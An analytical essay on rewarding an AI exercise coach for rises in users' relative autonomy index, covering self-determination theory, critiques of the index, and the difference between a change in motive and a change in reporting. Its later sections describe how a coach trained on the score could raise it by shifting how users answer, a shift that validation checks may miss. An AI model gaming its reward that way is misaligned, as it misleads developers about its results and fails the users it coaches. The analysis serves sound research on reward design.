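# Rewarding an AI coach on measured internalization: how the score can come apart from the motive

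## What it means to reward a coach for internalization

In psychology, internalization is the process by which a person takes in a goal or rule from outside until it no longer needs outside enforcement. The term is part of self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan sort motives by how far a person acts of their own will. Researchers measure internalization mainly with questionnaires that ask people why they do something, and they often combine the answers into a single number, the relative autonomy index. A developer could train an AI coach by measuring how much the index rises among its users and adjusting the coach to raise it further. A rising index may mean that people's motives have changed, but it may also mean that people now describe the same motives differently, in which case the developer would be rewarding the coach for internalization that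 hasn't happened.

Ruth, an invented user, is 54 and works at a desk. Her doctor tells her that her blood pressure is too high and that she should walk briskly for half an hour on most days. Ruth doesn't object, but she has no particular wish to do it. She installs a coaching app that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On the first day the app shows her a list of reasons for exercising and asks how true each one is of her. For eight weeks the coach chats with her, helps her plan walks and sends reminders. The app then shows her the same list again, and the coach's reward is the rise in her score on it.

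### The types of regulation

Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, explain the theory with the example of three girls who face the same biology exam. The first wants to become a veterinarian and willingly spends the weekend studying because the material matters for her plans. The second sits in front of the open textbook because her parents press her to, but she skims the pages and takes in little. The third studies very hard without anyone directly coercing her. When asked why, she says she felt she had to because she wanted to prove herself, be a model student and live up to her family's standards.

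The girl who skims the pages shows external regulation. She acts to gain a reward, avoid a punishment or satisfy a demand, and her studying depends on the demand. The dutiful girl shows introjected regulation. She has absorbed the family's standard and enforces it on herself through guilt, shame and a sense of worth that depends on the result. The future veterinarian shows identified regulation, a fuller internalization in which she accepts that the activity is important to her. If that acceptance also fits the rest of what she values, her regulation is integrated and internalization is complete. Deci and colleagues note that their example doesn't include enough detail to tell whether she has reached that point.

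All four are forms of extrinsic motivation, since each girl studies for the sake of something other than biology. A girl who studied because she found the material interesting would be intrinsically motivated. Intrinsic motivation doesn't come from internalizing a demand, because it involves no demand. In the theory, external and introjected reasons count as controlled, while identified, integrated and intrinsic reasons count as autonomous.

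Ruth could walk for any of the five kinds of reason, and for several at once.

| Type of regulation | What Ruth might say about her walks | Degree of self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| External | "My doctor will ask about it, and the app keeps reminding me." | Very low |
| Introjected | "I'd be ashamed of myself if I skipped one." | Moderately low |
| Identified | "Getting my blood pressure down matters to me." | Moderately high |
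| Integrated | "It goes with how I want to live, and with being fit enough to travel." | Very high |
| Intrinsic | "I like being out by the river." | Fully autonomous, though not a result of internalization |

Introjection deserves the most attention because it is already internal to the person. If Ruth walks because she would feel guilty otherwise, she needs no reminder. She may walk more regularly than she would if she merely agreed with her doctor, and an observer would count her as a success. Yet Deci and colleagues place introjected regulation "within the person but external to the self", and they describe evidence of its drawbacks. In a study of schoolchildren by Ryan and Connell, both introjected and identified reasons were correlated with the children's own reports of trying hard and with their parents' reports that they were motivated. Introjected reasons were also correlated with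 anxiety at school and poor ways of coping with failure, whereas identified reasons were correlated with interest, enjoyment and more constructive coping. Effort alone therefore does not distinguish the two kinds of motive, although these correlations cannot establish that the guilt produces the anxiety.

A good coach therefore aims for more than replacing the app's reminders with Ruth's own guilt. The relative autonomy index reflects this by lowering a person's score for controlled reasons, such as guilt or shame. A coach that shamed Ruth into walking would lose reward if she reported the shame.

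### Reward and proxy

A training reward is the number that a learning procedure adjusts an AI system to increase. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) defines it as a feedback signal that follows an action and guides the system towards a better policy, a policy being the system's rule for choosing what to do. In practice the system tries out different behaviour, the procedure compares the rewards, and whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely next time. The developer specifies the number and leaves the means of raising it to the procedure. (The same paper borrows the vocabulary of self-determination theory for AI systems themselves, and speaks of internalized motivation when a model absorbs the values of its reward model. Ruth's internalization is another matter, since it concerns her and not the coach.)

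If S₀ stands for Ruth's score on the first day and S₈ for her score after eight weeks, the coach's reward is

R = S₈ − S₀

The formula uses nothing else, so Ruth's steps, her blood pressure and the hours she spends in the app affect the reward only through her answers on the final day. The coach receives that reward once, after eight weeks of conversation, so a developer could not tell from Ruth's case alone which messages made the difference. The developer would have to pool data from many users or simulate them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, covers the second method, in which language models play the users during training. It describes simulated users who range from cooperative to vague and emotional, and one set of training environments that includes persuasion. A simulated Ruth could also fill in the questionnaire, but she would take no walks, so a coach trained on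 her would be rewarded for her answers alone.

The developer cares whether walking has become Ruth's own aim. No sensor detects that, so the questionnaire score serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies are unavoidable and often work well. A step count is a reasonable proxy for exercise as long as nobody has a reason to inflate it. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff, 2024) mentions users who hack a step counter to seem more active, and others who harm their health by exercising to keep a streak going. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to become less informative once someone uses it as a target.

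The law has several forms. In the step counter example, the user games the device. Ruth's case is slightly different because the pressure on the measure comes from training the coach, and Ruth may answer every question honestly.

### Why a designer would choose this reward

The obvious alternatives are engagement and adherence. Engagement means use of the app, such as messages sent, minutes spent and days on which Ruth comes back. Any app can log it easily. Alberts and colleagues observe that designers tend to make it their main concern because it is a simple measure of success and usually serves the developer's interest. They cite a survey of behaviour-change apps in Apple's App Store which found reminders to be the most popular motivating feature, probably overused because they bring users back. Research systems can have the same aim. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes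 a coaching component meant to increase user engagement and satisfaction, on the grounds that the perceived quality of coaching depends on both. But engagement doesn't measure whether Ruth becomes more active, since she could chat with such a coach every evening without leaving the house.

Adherence is closer to what her doctor ordered. The coach would earn reward for each planned walk Ruth completes, which a watch could verify. But it would earn the same reward whichever motive in the table above led her to walk. If hourly reminders get Ruth out of the door, the coach learns to send hourly reminders. Matthew Jörke, a computer scientist at Stanford, objects to commercial health apps on similar grounds in Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* (2026). He says they often treat coaching as an optimization problem and use the data they have collected to prescribe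 a workout plan for the user to follow.

Self-determination theory predicts that externally driven walks will stop when the reminders stop, and that internalized ones tend to continue. Some of the evidence that Deci and colleagues review supports this. Vallerand and Bissonnette measured the motivation of junior-college students at the start of a school year, and found that those still enrolled after the first semester had given more intrinsic, identified and integrated reasons than those who had dropped out. Williams and Deci followed medical students through a five-month course on interviewing patients. The students who became more autonomous in their learning also endorsed the course's values more strongly, and the change was still visible two years later. But commitment could lead students both to give autonomous reasons and to stay, without the reasons causing them to stay. The questionnaires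 also predicted later behaviour in studies where nobody was training a system to raise the scores, so they may predict it less well when a coach is rewarded for raising them.

The strongest reason to reward internalization comes from the review by Alberts and colleagues. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for work that applied self-determination theory to the design of technologies for changing one's own behaviour. The search returned 86 results with the theory's name in the abstract, of which 15 met their criteria, most of them about health and fitness. From these 15 they extracted 50 design suggestions, including choosing one's own goals, progress tracking, rewards, and competition between groups. They sorted the suggestions by the psychological need each was meant to serve, with 11 for autonomy, 22 for competence and 17 for relatedness, the sense of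 connection to other people.

The theory's purpose changed when it was applied in these designs. Ten of the 15 papers aimed at intrinsic motivation and only three at the integration of a goal or value. The stated aim was usually to keep people using the technology. Only one paper, on a game that teaches food literacy, explicitly mentioned helping people sustain the behaviour outside the game. Alberts and colleagues conclude that such technologies may sustain a behaviour only while the user enjoys the app, and enjoyment fades. They cite a study in which users uninstalled about 53% of mobile health apps within 30 days of downloading them.

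The review covers only 15 papers from one library, four of them short abstracts or preliminary reports, and one author did the initial coding. The papers also describe research designs, so they don't show what the tens of thousands of health apps on sale are built to do. Still, the review's diagnosis is specific and suggests a remedy. If designers keep optimizing engagement because they measure it, they should measure internalization and optimize that instead. The coach in Ruth's phone, built this way, gets no reward for keeping her in the app, and in principle the reward should lead it to make itself unnecessary.

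### How researchers evaluate current coaches

Existing AI coaches face much milder tests. GPTCoach, a chatbot for physical activity, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and conducts the opening conversation of an established coaching programme. It draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor brings out the client's own reasons for change and avoids prescribing. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) had 16 people talk with it for one session of about an hour. Trained coders checked the transcripts and found that 93% of the coach's coded behaviours were consistent with the method or neutral towards it. In a survey, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 for feeling supported and 4.0 for feeling motivated to change. The study did not measure whether anyone exercised more, since in the researchers' view a long trial of behaviour change is often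 the wrong way to evaluate an early-stage technology.

Aimi, a more recent coach, also uses motivational interviewing. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) compares it with a novice human coach and a scripted chatbot. Eighteen adults had a text conversation of about 20 minutes with each. One expert coded the transcripts for several things, including change talk, which is what a client says in favour of changing. Change talk made up a median of 91% of the relevant client statements with Aimi, 73% with the human and 67% with the scripted chatbot. The participants' own ratings, including how motivated they felt, did not differ significantly between the coaches.

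The researchers asked the participants in that study to play a physically inactive person, but 12 of the 18 already met the usual guideline of 150 minutes of activity a week. The high share of change talk is therefore a result about conversation, which is legitimate for testing whether Aimi follows the method. It would be nearly worthless as a measure of motive, because most of the participants had no inactivity to overcome.

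Bloom, the successor to GPTCoach, is closer to Ruth's situation. For four weeks, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people an activity app with a language-model coach and 28 people the same app without any language-model features. Both groups became more active than before. Those with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, reported enjoying exercise more and believed more strongly that their activity was doing them good, but their watch data showed no clear advantage over the other group. In interviews, the two groups also used substantially different language to describe how their beliefs had changed.

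Jörke and colleagues interpret the Bloom results as a shift in mindset that may come before a lasting change in behaviour. They could well be right, and four weeks would be too short to see that change. But the data fit a less welcome interpretation equally well: a month of friendly conversation about exercise changed how people talk about exercise and little else. The study was not designed to distinguish between the two. It was too small to detect modest differences in activity between the groups, its survey results are descriptive, and the relative autonomy index is not among the measures it lists.

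### How hypothetical the case is

As of October 2026, no published AI coach appears to use the relative autonomy index as its training reward. GPTCoach, Aimi and Bloom use off-the-shelf models steered by written instructions, and their developers did not train those models on any user outcome. A company could train such a coach without disclosing it, but there is no evidence that one has.

The parts of a coach rewarded for internalization already exist separately. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) reports that researchers have applied reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards, to support for physical activity, quitting smoking and dental care. In these systems the algorithm learns from users' responses which intervention to offer a person in a given state. *MIThinker* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to motivational interviewing, training a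 small language model to produce a counsellor's private reasoning before each reply. The model's reward is the sum of three scores, none of which depends on what happens to the client: whether the reasoning has the required components, whether it agrees with reference answers, and whether it is coherent.

The nearest published reward for a health coach built on a language model comes from Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. For each of the coach's replies they compute

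R = α·R_user + β·R_tool + γ·R_eng

where R_user comes from the user's rating of one to five stars, R_tool is +1 or −1 according to whether a tool such as a web search worked, and R_eng is a small term for engagement, which covers matters like speed and clarity. The weights depend on the user. For people with low health literacy the star rating counts for 0.6 of the total, and for people with high health literacy 0.3. Ozolcer and Bae did not train the coach on this reward. They kept the language model fixed and estimated, from the logged conversations of seven students, how different rules for using tools would have scored. The rule of always using a tool had the highest average, yet by the same estimates it served users with low health literacy and high confidence worse than never using one. Seven students are far too few to establish the pattern, but the calculation illustrates how a reward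 can rise on average while some users do worse.

To get from there to Ruth's coach, a developer would replace the star rating with the change in questionnaire score and then train on it. Existing methods suffice for both steps. Nobody has directly tested whether the result would distort Ruth's answers. The risk is an inference from related evidence about how people report their motives and about language models trained on human approval. For instance, *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports that counselling models tuned to preferences can become more attuned to the client but less persistent with the client's goal. It tested three openly available models at small scale, and none had a reward based on internalization.

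## How the relative autonomy index turns motives into a number

The list of reasons in Ruth's app follows a format that the psychologists Ryan and Connell (1989) devised for schoolchildren in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*. They first interviewed children about why they did their homework, worked in class, tried to answer questions and tried to do well in school. From their answers and from the theory, Ryan and Connell wrote four types of reasons: external, introjected, identified and intrinsic. A child filling in the questionnaire marks how true each printed reason is of her, from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true), instead of giving reasons of her own.

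The standard form lists 32 reasons. *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires*, a guide to these scales on the theory's website, includes the full form and gives the weight of each type of reason in the relative autonomy index (RAI).

| Type of reason | Example: "Why do I do my homework?" | Number of reasons | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't." | 9 | −2 |
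| Introjected | "Because I will feel bad about myself if I don't do it." | 9 | −1 |
| Identified | "Because I want to understand the subject." | 7 | +1 |
| Intrinsic | "Because it's fun." | 7 | +2 |

The table has no row for integrated regulation because, according to the guide, children are very unlikely to have reached it. Questionnaires for adults often omit it too. *A review and empirical comparison of motivation scoring methods* (Howard, Gagné and colleagues, 2020) reports that scale developers leave it out because they cannot separate it statistically from the neighbouring types of motivation. A coach trained on the standard formula would therefore get no specific reward for bringing Ruth to what the theory treats as the final stage of internalization.

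Adults usually answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The version closest to Ruth's situation is for patients with diabetes. It lists 19 reasons for taking medication, following a diet and exercising, such as "I just do it because my doctor said to" and "I'd feel guilty if I didn't watch my diet and exercise", and sorts them into only two groups, autonomous and controlled. Exercise researchers also have a questionnaire that covers all four types, and we can assume Ruth's app uses something like it.

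Ryan and Connell sharply distinguished the reasons a person is "willing or able to endorse" from the real motives behind the behaviour. They wanted to know how people understand and describe their own purposes, and wrote that the question of real motives was not directly relevant to their study. A developer who rewards a coach for the score needs people's descriptions to reflect their real motives, which the study did not set out to show.

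### From ratings to a score

The researcher first averages the ratings within each type, so that nine external reasons don't outweigh seven intrinsic ones, and then combines the four averages:

RAI = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

This is the formula in the guide. On ratings from 1 to 7, the highest score is 2 × 7 + 7 − 1 − 2 × 1 = 18 and the lowest is −18. On the children's four-point scale, the range is −9 to +9. Across three of Ryan and Connell's school samples, the average ratings were 2.32 for intrinsic reasons, 3.23 for identified, 2.71 for introjected and 2.85 for external. Those averages give an index of about −0.5, slightly on the controlled side, even though the children rated identified reasons highest.

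The four weights add up to zero, so anyone who gives the same answer throughout scores zero. A man who rates every reason 1 has no reason to exercise, while a woman who rates every reason 7 enjoys exercise, values it, feels guilty when she skips it and has people pushing her to do it. Both score 0, though we would expect them to behave differently. In *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum*, a study of 965 American and Russian students, Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2015) excluded everyone who had given the same answer to every question.

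Because the weights sum to zero, the score also stays the same if a person's tendency to agree with questionnaire items adds one point to every rating. But a tendency to give extreme answers does change the score. Ratings of 5 for both autonomous types and 3 for both controlled types give 6, while ratings of 7 and 1 give 18, even though both people rank their reasons in the same order. In the four samples that Sheldon and colleagues collected, the index correlated at 0.29 to 0.71 with a measure of how extreme a person's answers were, and they suggest that it may combine autonomy with this tendency.

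Suppose that Ruth's averages on the first day are 3 for intrinsic reasons, 5 for identified, 4 for introjected and 4 for external. Her score is 6 + 5 − 4 − 8 = −1. Eight weeks later, her averages for introjected and external reasons have both fallen to 2, and the other two are unchanged. Her score is now 6 + 5 − 2 − 4 = 5, so the coach receives a reward of 6, even though she doesn't value or enjoy exercise any more than before.

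The fall in the last two ratings has three possible explanations, and the score is 5 under each. The first is that the pressure has gone. Perhaps her doctor has stopped asking, she no longer scolds herself over a missed walk, and she still goes out. This is real progress because she acts less under compulsion, which the theory counts as a gain, even though the goal is no more her own than it was. The second explanation involves no progress, because guilt and the doctor's questions still get her out of the door and she has merely stopped mentioning them after eight weeks of talk about choice. The third is that the pressure has gone and she has stopped walking too.

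Ruth's score could rise by 19 points, from −1 to the maximum. Nine of those points would come from rating guilt and outside pressure at the bottom of the scale, eight from saying that she loves exercise, and two from accepting more fully that it matters to her. A developer who wants Ruth to make the goal her own has therefore chosen a reward that offers the fewest points for that change.

### Whether motives lie on one line

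Subtracting one type of reason from another makes sense only if the types lie at different points on a single dimension. Ryan and Connell's evidence for this is a pattern called a simplex, in which neighbouring types correlate more strongly than distant ones. In a first sample of 355 children, fear that the teacher would yell correlated at 0.30 with shame, at 0.12 with wanting to learn and at −0.16 with finding homework fun. Fun correlated at 0.41 with wanting to learn and at 0.09 with shame. These correlations put the types in the order that the theory predicts.

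Some of that order came from selection. Ryan and Connell discarded eight of their original 34 reasons because the answers varied too little or did not fit the pattern. They then tested the remaining 26 on 718 children from three other school districts and found the ordered pattern again, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. A more serious limitation is that motives can fall in order without being opposites. A correlation of −0.16 means that children who do homework for fun are only slightly less likely than others to fear the teacher, yet in the index a point of fear cancels a point of fun.

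Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, used Rasch analysis to test the continuum. This method tries to place people and questionnaire items on one line, much as an arithmetic test can rank both pupils and problems because a pupil who solves the hard problems usually solves the easy ones. If one line explains the answers, only random noise should remain. Chemolli and Gagné applied the method to a questionnaire on work and another on education, concluded that the evidence for a continuum was weak, and argued against using the index at all.

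In Chemolli and Gagné's supplementary figures, the individual items fitted the model acceptably, with only two on the education questionnaire slightly outside the usual limits. Many people's answers, however, fitted badly. On the work questionnaire, about 22% of people answered more erratically than the model allows, and another 30% answered more regularly than it predicts. On the education questionnaire, each figure was roughly 15%. They conclude that for more than 1,000 people in the work sample, the estimated position on the line is a poor guide to where they really stand. A developer who trains an AI coach on individual users' scores would be relying on estimates like these.

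Sheldon and colleagues replied that this was the wrong test. A Rasch model assumes that answers to any two items are unrelated once the line is taken into account. But two items about guilt are still related, which is why researchers put them in the same subscale. A poor fit is therefore expected, and in their view it doesn't settle whether the subscales themselves follow an order.

To test the order directly, they gathered every item they could find in existing scales, reduced them to short, plain statements and kept the best 24, four for each of six types. The six were the four types in Ruth's questionnaire, with introjection split into a negative form (avoiding guilt) and a positive form (wanting to feel proud), plus amotivation, which means having no reason one can name. They then used multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that those with similar answers lie close together. The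 items formed a semicircle that ran from amotivation to intrinsic motivation in the predicted sequence. When the researchers forced the map onto a straight line, identified and intrinsic reasons fell at the same point. A strict simplex with equal steps explained between 38% and 71% of the variation in the correlations, depending on the sample. The published version, *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum* (2017), reaffirms the continuum and recommends a single unweighted index.

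The two sides have since moved closer. Gagné and Ryan co-wrote *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination* (Litalien, Morin and colleagues, 2017), a study of 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students. The study used a bifactor model, which splits each answer into a part that all the reasons share and a part specific to its type. *Using Bifactor-Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling to Test for a Continuum Structure* applied the same technique to Canadian employees. Its results support a continuum, but the separate types explained differences between people that the shared part did not.

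These models support the ordering of the motives better than they support subtracting some from others. Howard and colleagues report that in earlier bifactor studies the shared part rose strongly with intrinsic and identified reasons, moderately with introjected ones and weakly with external ones. External reasons therefore added slightly to the shared part, whereas the index subtracts them with double weight. Stenling, Martin and Hargreaves (2023), in *Factor Structure, Criterion-Related Validity, and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance*, analysed answers from 1,447 middle-aged women in New Zealand about why they ate as they did. They concluded that the shared part reflects a person's total self-determination rather than self-determination relative to outside control.

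Introjection causes the most trouble because researchers disagree about which side of the subtraction it belongs on. The children's form classes feeling "really proud of myself" as introjected, so pride lowers the score. In Sheldon and colleagues' index, wanting to feel proud raises it. The guide also describes a questionnaire for people entering treatment for alcoholism, some of them under court order. The outside pressure on them was so coercive that guilt grouped statistically with personal conviction, and the scoring key counts both as internalized reasons. If Ruth says she walks to feel proud of herself, the coach gains or loses reward depending on which of these keys the developer copied.

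### Other ways to score the same answers

Howard and colleagues point out that no published evidence supports the weights of 2 and 1. The weights also seem to make little difference. Sheldon and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.97 or higher in each of the four samples they tested. The diabetes questionnaire uses an unweighted index, the average autonomous rating minus the average controlled rating. With two equally long subscales on each side, Ruth's score would rise from 0 to 2 on a scale from −6 to 6. That gain is a sixth of the range, the same fraction as on the weighted index.

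Ünlü (2016), in *Adjusting Potentially Confounded Scoring Protocols for Motivation Aggregation in Organismic Integration Theory*, objects that the index counts identified reasons as wholly internal and introjected ones as wholly external, when the theory describes both as mixtures. His remedy first estimates from data how far each intermediate type resembles the two poles. For identified regulation he writes

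identified = π₁ × intrinsic + π₂ × external

where π₁ and π₂ are shares that cannot be negative and add up to 1. He does the same for introjected regulation. The adjusted index adds up all the internal shares, subtracts all the external shares and divides by three, after taking one point off each rating so that the scale starts at zero.

The effect on Ruth's score depends on the shares. If identified reasons were 70% internal and introjected reasons 40% internal, her score would rise from 0 to 0.8 on a scale from −2.4 to 2.8. These shares are invented, because Ünlü's article is a proposal and reports no new data. That rise is 15% of the range, compared with 17% for the usual index. The adjustment separates the woman who rates everything 7 from the man who rates everything 1, but only by 0.4 points. It can't distinguish a user who feels less pressure from one who only reports less, because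 it uses the same four ratings.

In the broadest comparison, Howard and colleagues scored six data sets in several ways and checked how well the scores accounted for outcomes such as grades, burnout and life satisfaction. The data sets covered employees, volunteers, school pupils, exercising students, physical education pupils and athletes.

| Scoring method | What it produces | Average variance explained | Average performance relative to separate scores |
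|---|---|---|---|
| Relative autonomy index | One weighted sum | 13.4% | 67% |
| Higher-order model | One autonomous and one controlled score | 14.3% | 75% |
| Separate scores (confirmatory factor analysis) | One score for each type | 18.8% | 100% |
| Exploratory structural equation model | One score for each type, with items free to count towards several types | 18.1% | 95% |
| Bifactor version of that model | One shared score, plus what is peculiar to each type | 20.3% | 102% |

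Combining everything into one number thus lost about a third of the predictive information. The loss varied by outcome, as the index was among the best predictors of pupils' grades but the worst predictor of their engagement. The more elaborate methods have drawbacks too, since the bifactor model gave no usable solution in two of the six samples, including the one on exercise.

Examples in the same article suggest that the index loses information. Among the volunteers, introjected reasons went along with more initiative and a stronger intention to stay, but an index that subtracts those reasons will hide this. Howard and colleagues also cite a study of competitive swimmers in which introjection predicted who was still swimming after one year but not after two. External pressure made no significant difference in the first year but predicted dropping out by the second. An index with fixed weights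 cannot represent effects that change over time.

They advise researchers to keep the types separate where the question allows it. A developer who wants a training reward cannot simply do that, because the kind of learning procedure described earlier needs one number to increase. Someone would still have to choose weights, deciding how much a point of guilt counts against a point of enjoyment.

### How well the answers predict behaviour

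For a coach, the predictions that matter are about what people do later, and the scores' record there is mixed even when nobody is training a system on them. In the exercise sample that Howard and colleagues used, 233 American university students rated their reasons for exercising and then reported, at two later points within eight weeks, how often they had exercised in the past week. Separate scores for the four types explained as little as 1.5% of the variance in exercise, the lowest result for any outcome in the comparison. The index is a weighted sum of those four scores, so it could hardly have done better. At the other extreme, separate scores explained 56% of the variance in burnout among employees. But the employees reported both their burnout and their motives in questionnaires, and two sets of answers from one person tend to agree for reasons that have little to do with behaviour.

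Results pooled from many studies look more favourable. *Self-Determination Theory Informed Research for Promoting Physical Activity* (Ntoumanis and Moller, 2025) reviews several recent meta-analyses. These mostly treat autonomous and controlled motivation separately, so they bear on the index only indirectly. In one, Sheeran and colleagues found that 56 health programmes based on the theory raised physical activity by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The figure was 0.29 where devices measured the activity and 0.23 where participants reported it themselves, so the improvement was evidently not limited to self-reports.

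A follow-up by the same group, with 67 studies, found medium-sized changes in health behaviour where programmes had increased autonomous motivation and, to a lesser extent, people's sense of competence, and far smaller changes where they had increased neither. Another meta-analysis, by Ntoumanis and colleagues, covers 73 programmes and links gains in autonomous motivation at the end of a programme to better health behaviour at a later follow-up. This is close to what the developer of Ruth's coach hopes for, but it is a correlation between programmes, and those that raised motivation may have been better in other ways too.

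The controlled half of the index has much weaker support. The 73 programmes reduced controlled motivation only slightly, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it falls a long way. An older review of 66 exercise studies, also described by Ntoumanis and Moller, found that external reasons were associated with less exercise or were unrelated to it, while introjected reasons were associated with more exercise in some cases and less in others. All six points of Ruth's improvement came from those two types, whereas the best evidence that rising scores precede lasting behaviour concerns increases in autonomous motivation, which she did not report.

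### Whether people can fake the score

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Neither Sheldon and colleagues nor Howard and colleagues measured it or asked any participants to answer as favourably as they could, so their results don't show how much a person with a reason to impress could raise their score on the index.

An adult can easily tell that a health coach would prefer "choices I really want to make" to "because my doctor said to", so a user who wanted to please could reach the maximum score of 18 in a minute or two. People don't seem to do this when nothing depends on their answers. The children in Ryan and Connell's samples rated external reasons, such as rules and fear of trouble, higher on average than enjoyment, which is unlikely to be how a child would flatter a teacher. Their candour supports using the questionnaire in research, but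 it is weaker evidence that Ruth is candid with an app that has spent eight weeks encouraging her.

### An imprecise index and one that fails under pressure

Much of the criticism above concerns precision. The guide puts the reliability of the autonomous and controlled subscales in one adult questionnaire at about 0.80 and 0.75, where 1 would mean no random error. Subtracting one score from another makes matters worse, because the errors of both remain while much of what they share drops out. For two scores that vary equally, the standard formula is

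reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If the two subscales correlated at 0.3, the index would have a reliability of 0.68. The coach's reward is the difference between two such indices. If those correlated at 0.5, the reward's reliability would be 0.36, and nearly two-thirds of the variation in reward between users would be noise. These correlations are assumptions, but not extreme ones.

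A developer could tolerate that, because random errors push some users' scores up and others' down, and over ten thousand users they nearly cancel. Better items and the scoring methods that Howard and colleagues favour would reduce them further.

Neither remedy helps if the index stops measuring motives once the coach is rewarded for raising it. Suppose a certain way of talking leads users to rate all the external reasons one point lower, whatever their motives. Every user who hears it gains two points on the index. These errors all run in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't average them away and instead makes the gain a clearer training signal.

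Ordinary validation studies are poorly suited to detecting this because nobody in them adjusts anything to raise the score. Stenling and colleagues tested whether their eating questionnaire kept its meaning over time by comparing 803 women's answers with those the same women gave five years later. The items related to the underlying motives in the same way both times, which is reassuring, but only about a postal survey with no coach involved. A developer could run the same check on coached users. The check would detect a shift in the answers to a few items, but not a coach's lowering of all the external ratings equally, because a uniform fall in the ratings looks the same in the data as a fall in the pressure itself.

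## Changing a motive and changing how it is reported

Ruth's score rose from −1 to 5 because she rated guilt and outside pressure lower after eight weeks, which she could have done whether or not her reasons for walking had changed. A motive change is a change in what moves a person to act. Suppose that on the first day Ruth would have stopped walking if her doctor lost interest, but that she would now carry on. Her motives have then changed, whether or not a questionnaire measures it. A reporting change is a change in her answers about her motives that is not caused by a change in the motives.

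Both can happen during the same eight weeks, so it helps to split the coach's reward into two parts. Let m stand for Ruth's motives and r for the way she turns them into ratings. That covers how she understands the items, how strong a feeling must be before she gives it a 5, what she remembers, and what she would like the coach to think. Her score on the first day is r₀(m₀), her score after eight weeks is r₈(m₈), and the reward is

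R = [r₀(m₈) − r₀(m₀)] + [r₈(m₈) − r₀(m₈)]

The first bracket is the motive change and the second is the reporting change. The term r₀(m₈), which appears in both, is the score Ruth would give with her present motives if she still answered as she did on the first day. If that score were 1, two of the six points would come from changed motives and four from changed reporting. The developer sees only −1 and 5, and has to estimate the 1. (The split is partly a convention, since measuring the motive change by her new way of answering could give somewhat different shares.)

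A change in reporting need not be dishonest or mistaken. If Ruth misread an item on the first day and reads it correctly eight weeks later, her answer changes even though her motives haven't, and the later answer is more accurate.

### How researchers separate the two

| Kind of reporting change | What happens to Ruth's answer | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering to please the coach | She knows that her doctor's questions get her out of the door, but rates them low to look like a success. | Tell a random half of the users that the coach will never receive their answers, and compare how much the scores rise. |
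| Using the scale differently | She feels as guilty as before, but now saves a 4 for worse guilt. | Test whether some items have shifted relative to others, or ask her to rate her first day again. |
| Taking the words in a new sense | "Choice" used to mean that she had picked the walk herself, and now means that she didn't refuse it. | Test whether the same items still rise and fall together. |
| Misremembering where a goal came from | She believes that the early walks were her own idea. | Compare her memory with a record of who proposed what. |

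Organizational psychologists met this problem in the 1970s, when they gave staff questionnaires before and after workplace improvement programmes. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, distinguished three types of change in the answers. Alpha change is a change in level on a scale that keeps its meaning, as when Ruth feels less guilt. Beta change is a recalibration of the scale, as when she feels the same guilt but now calls it mild. Gamma change is a redefinition of the thing being measured, as when she stops classing the feeling as guilt and calls it caring about her health. The scheme has no category for a person who knows the accurate answer but gives another, or for one who has forgotten where a goal came from.

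Health researchers call much the same thing response shift. A patient who rated her tiredness at 7 out of 10 before chemotherapy may give the same tiredness a 4 afterwards, because she has learned how tired a person can be. *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) defines response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. The change can come from new internal standards, new values, or a new definition of what the person is rating.

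The part about values does not apply to Ruth. When a patient in a quality-of-life study comes to care more about her family and less about her career, she has changed the criteria by which she judges her life. But in a study of motivation, a change in what matters to Ruth is part of the motive change that the developer hopes for. Using the health researchers' methods to subtract everything they call response shift would therefore subtract some of the internalization too.

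The usual statistical method treats each rating as a product of an underlying motive that nobody observes directly:

rating = τ + λ × motive + error

Here τ is the item's baseline and λ is how strongly the rating follows the motive. A researcher fits this model to many users' answers from both occasions, holding each item's τ and λ constant between them. If the model fits badly, she lets the values change one at a time to find out which items changed. *Using Structural Equation Modeling to Detect Response Shifts and True Change* (Oort, 2005) matches the results to the kinds of response shift. A change in an item's τ, or in the size of its error, indicates recalibration. A change in the size of λ indicates that the item has become more or less important to what people are rating. If an item stops following one motive and starts following another, that indicates redefinition. Any remaining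 change in the average motive counts as true change.

The method depends on some items keeping the same relation to the motive they measure. Suppose three guilt items have λ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If guilt falls by two units, the average ratings fall by 2, 1.6 and 1. If the coach's way of talking lowers only one of the ratings, the model will show that this item doesn't fit the pattern. But if it lowers all three by 2, 1.6 and 1, the data are identical to those from a real fall in guilt. The method also describes groups, so it could show that users in general had recalibrated an item, but not whether Ruth had.

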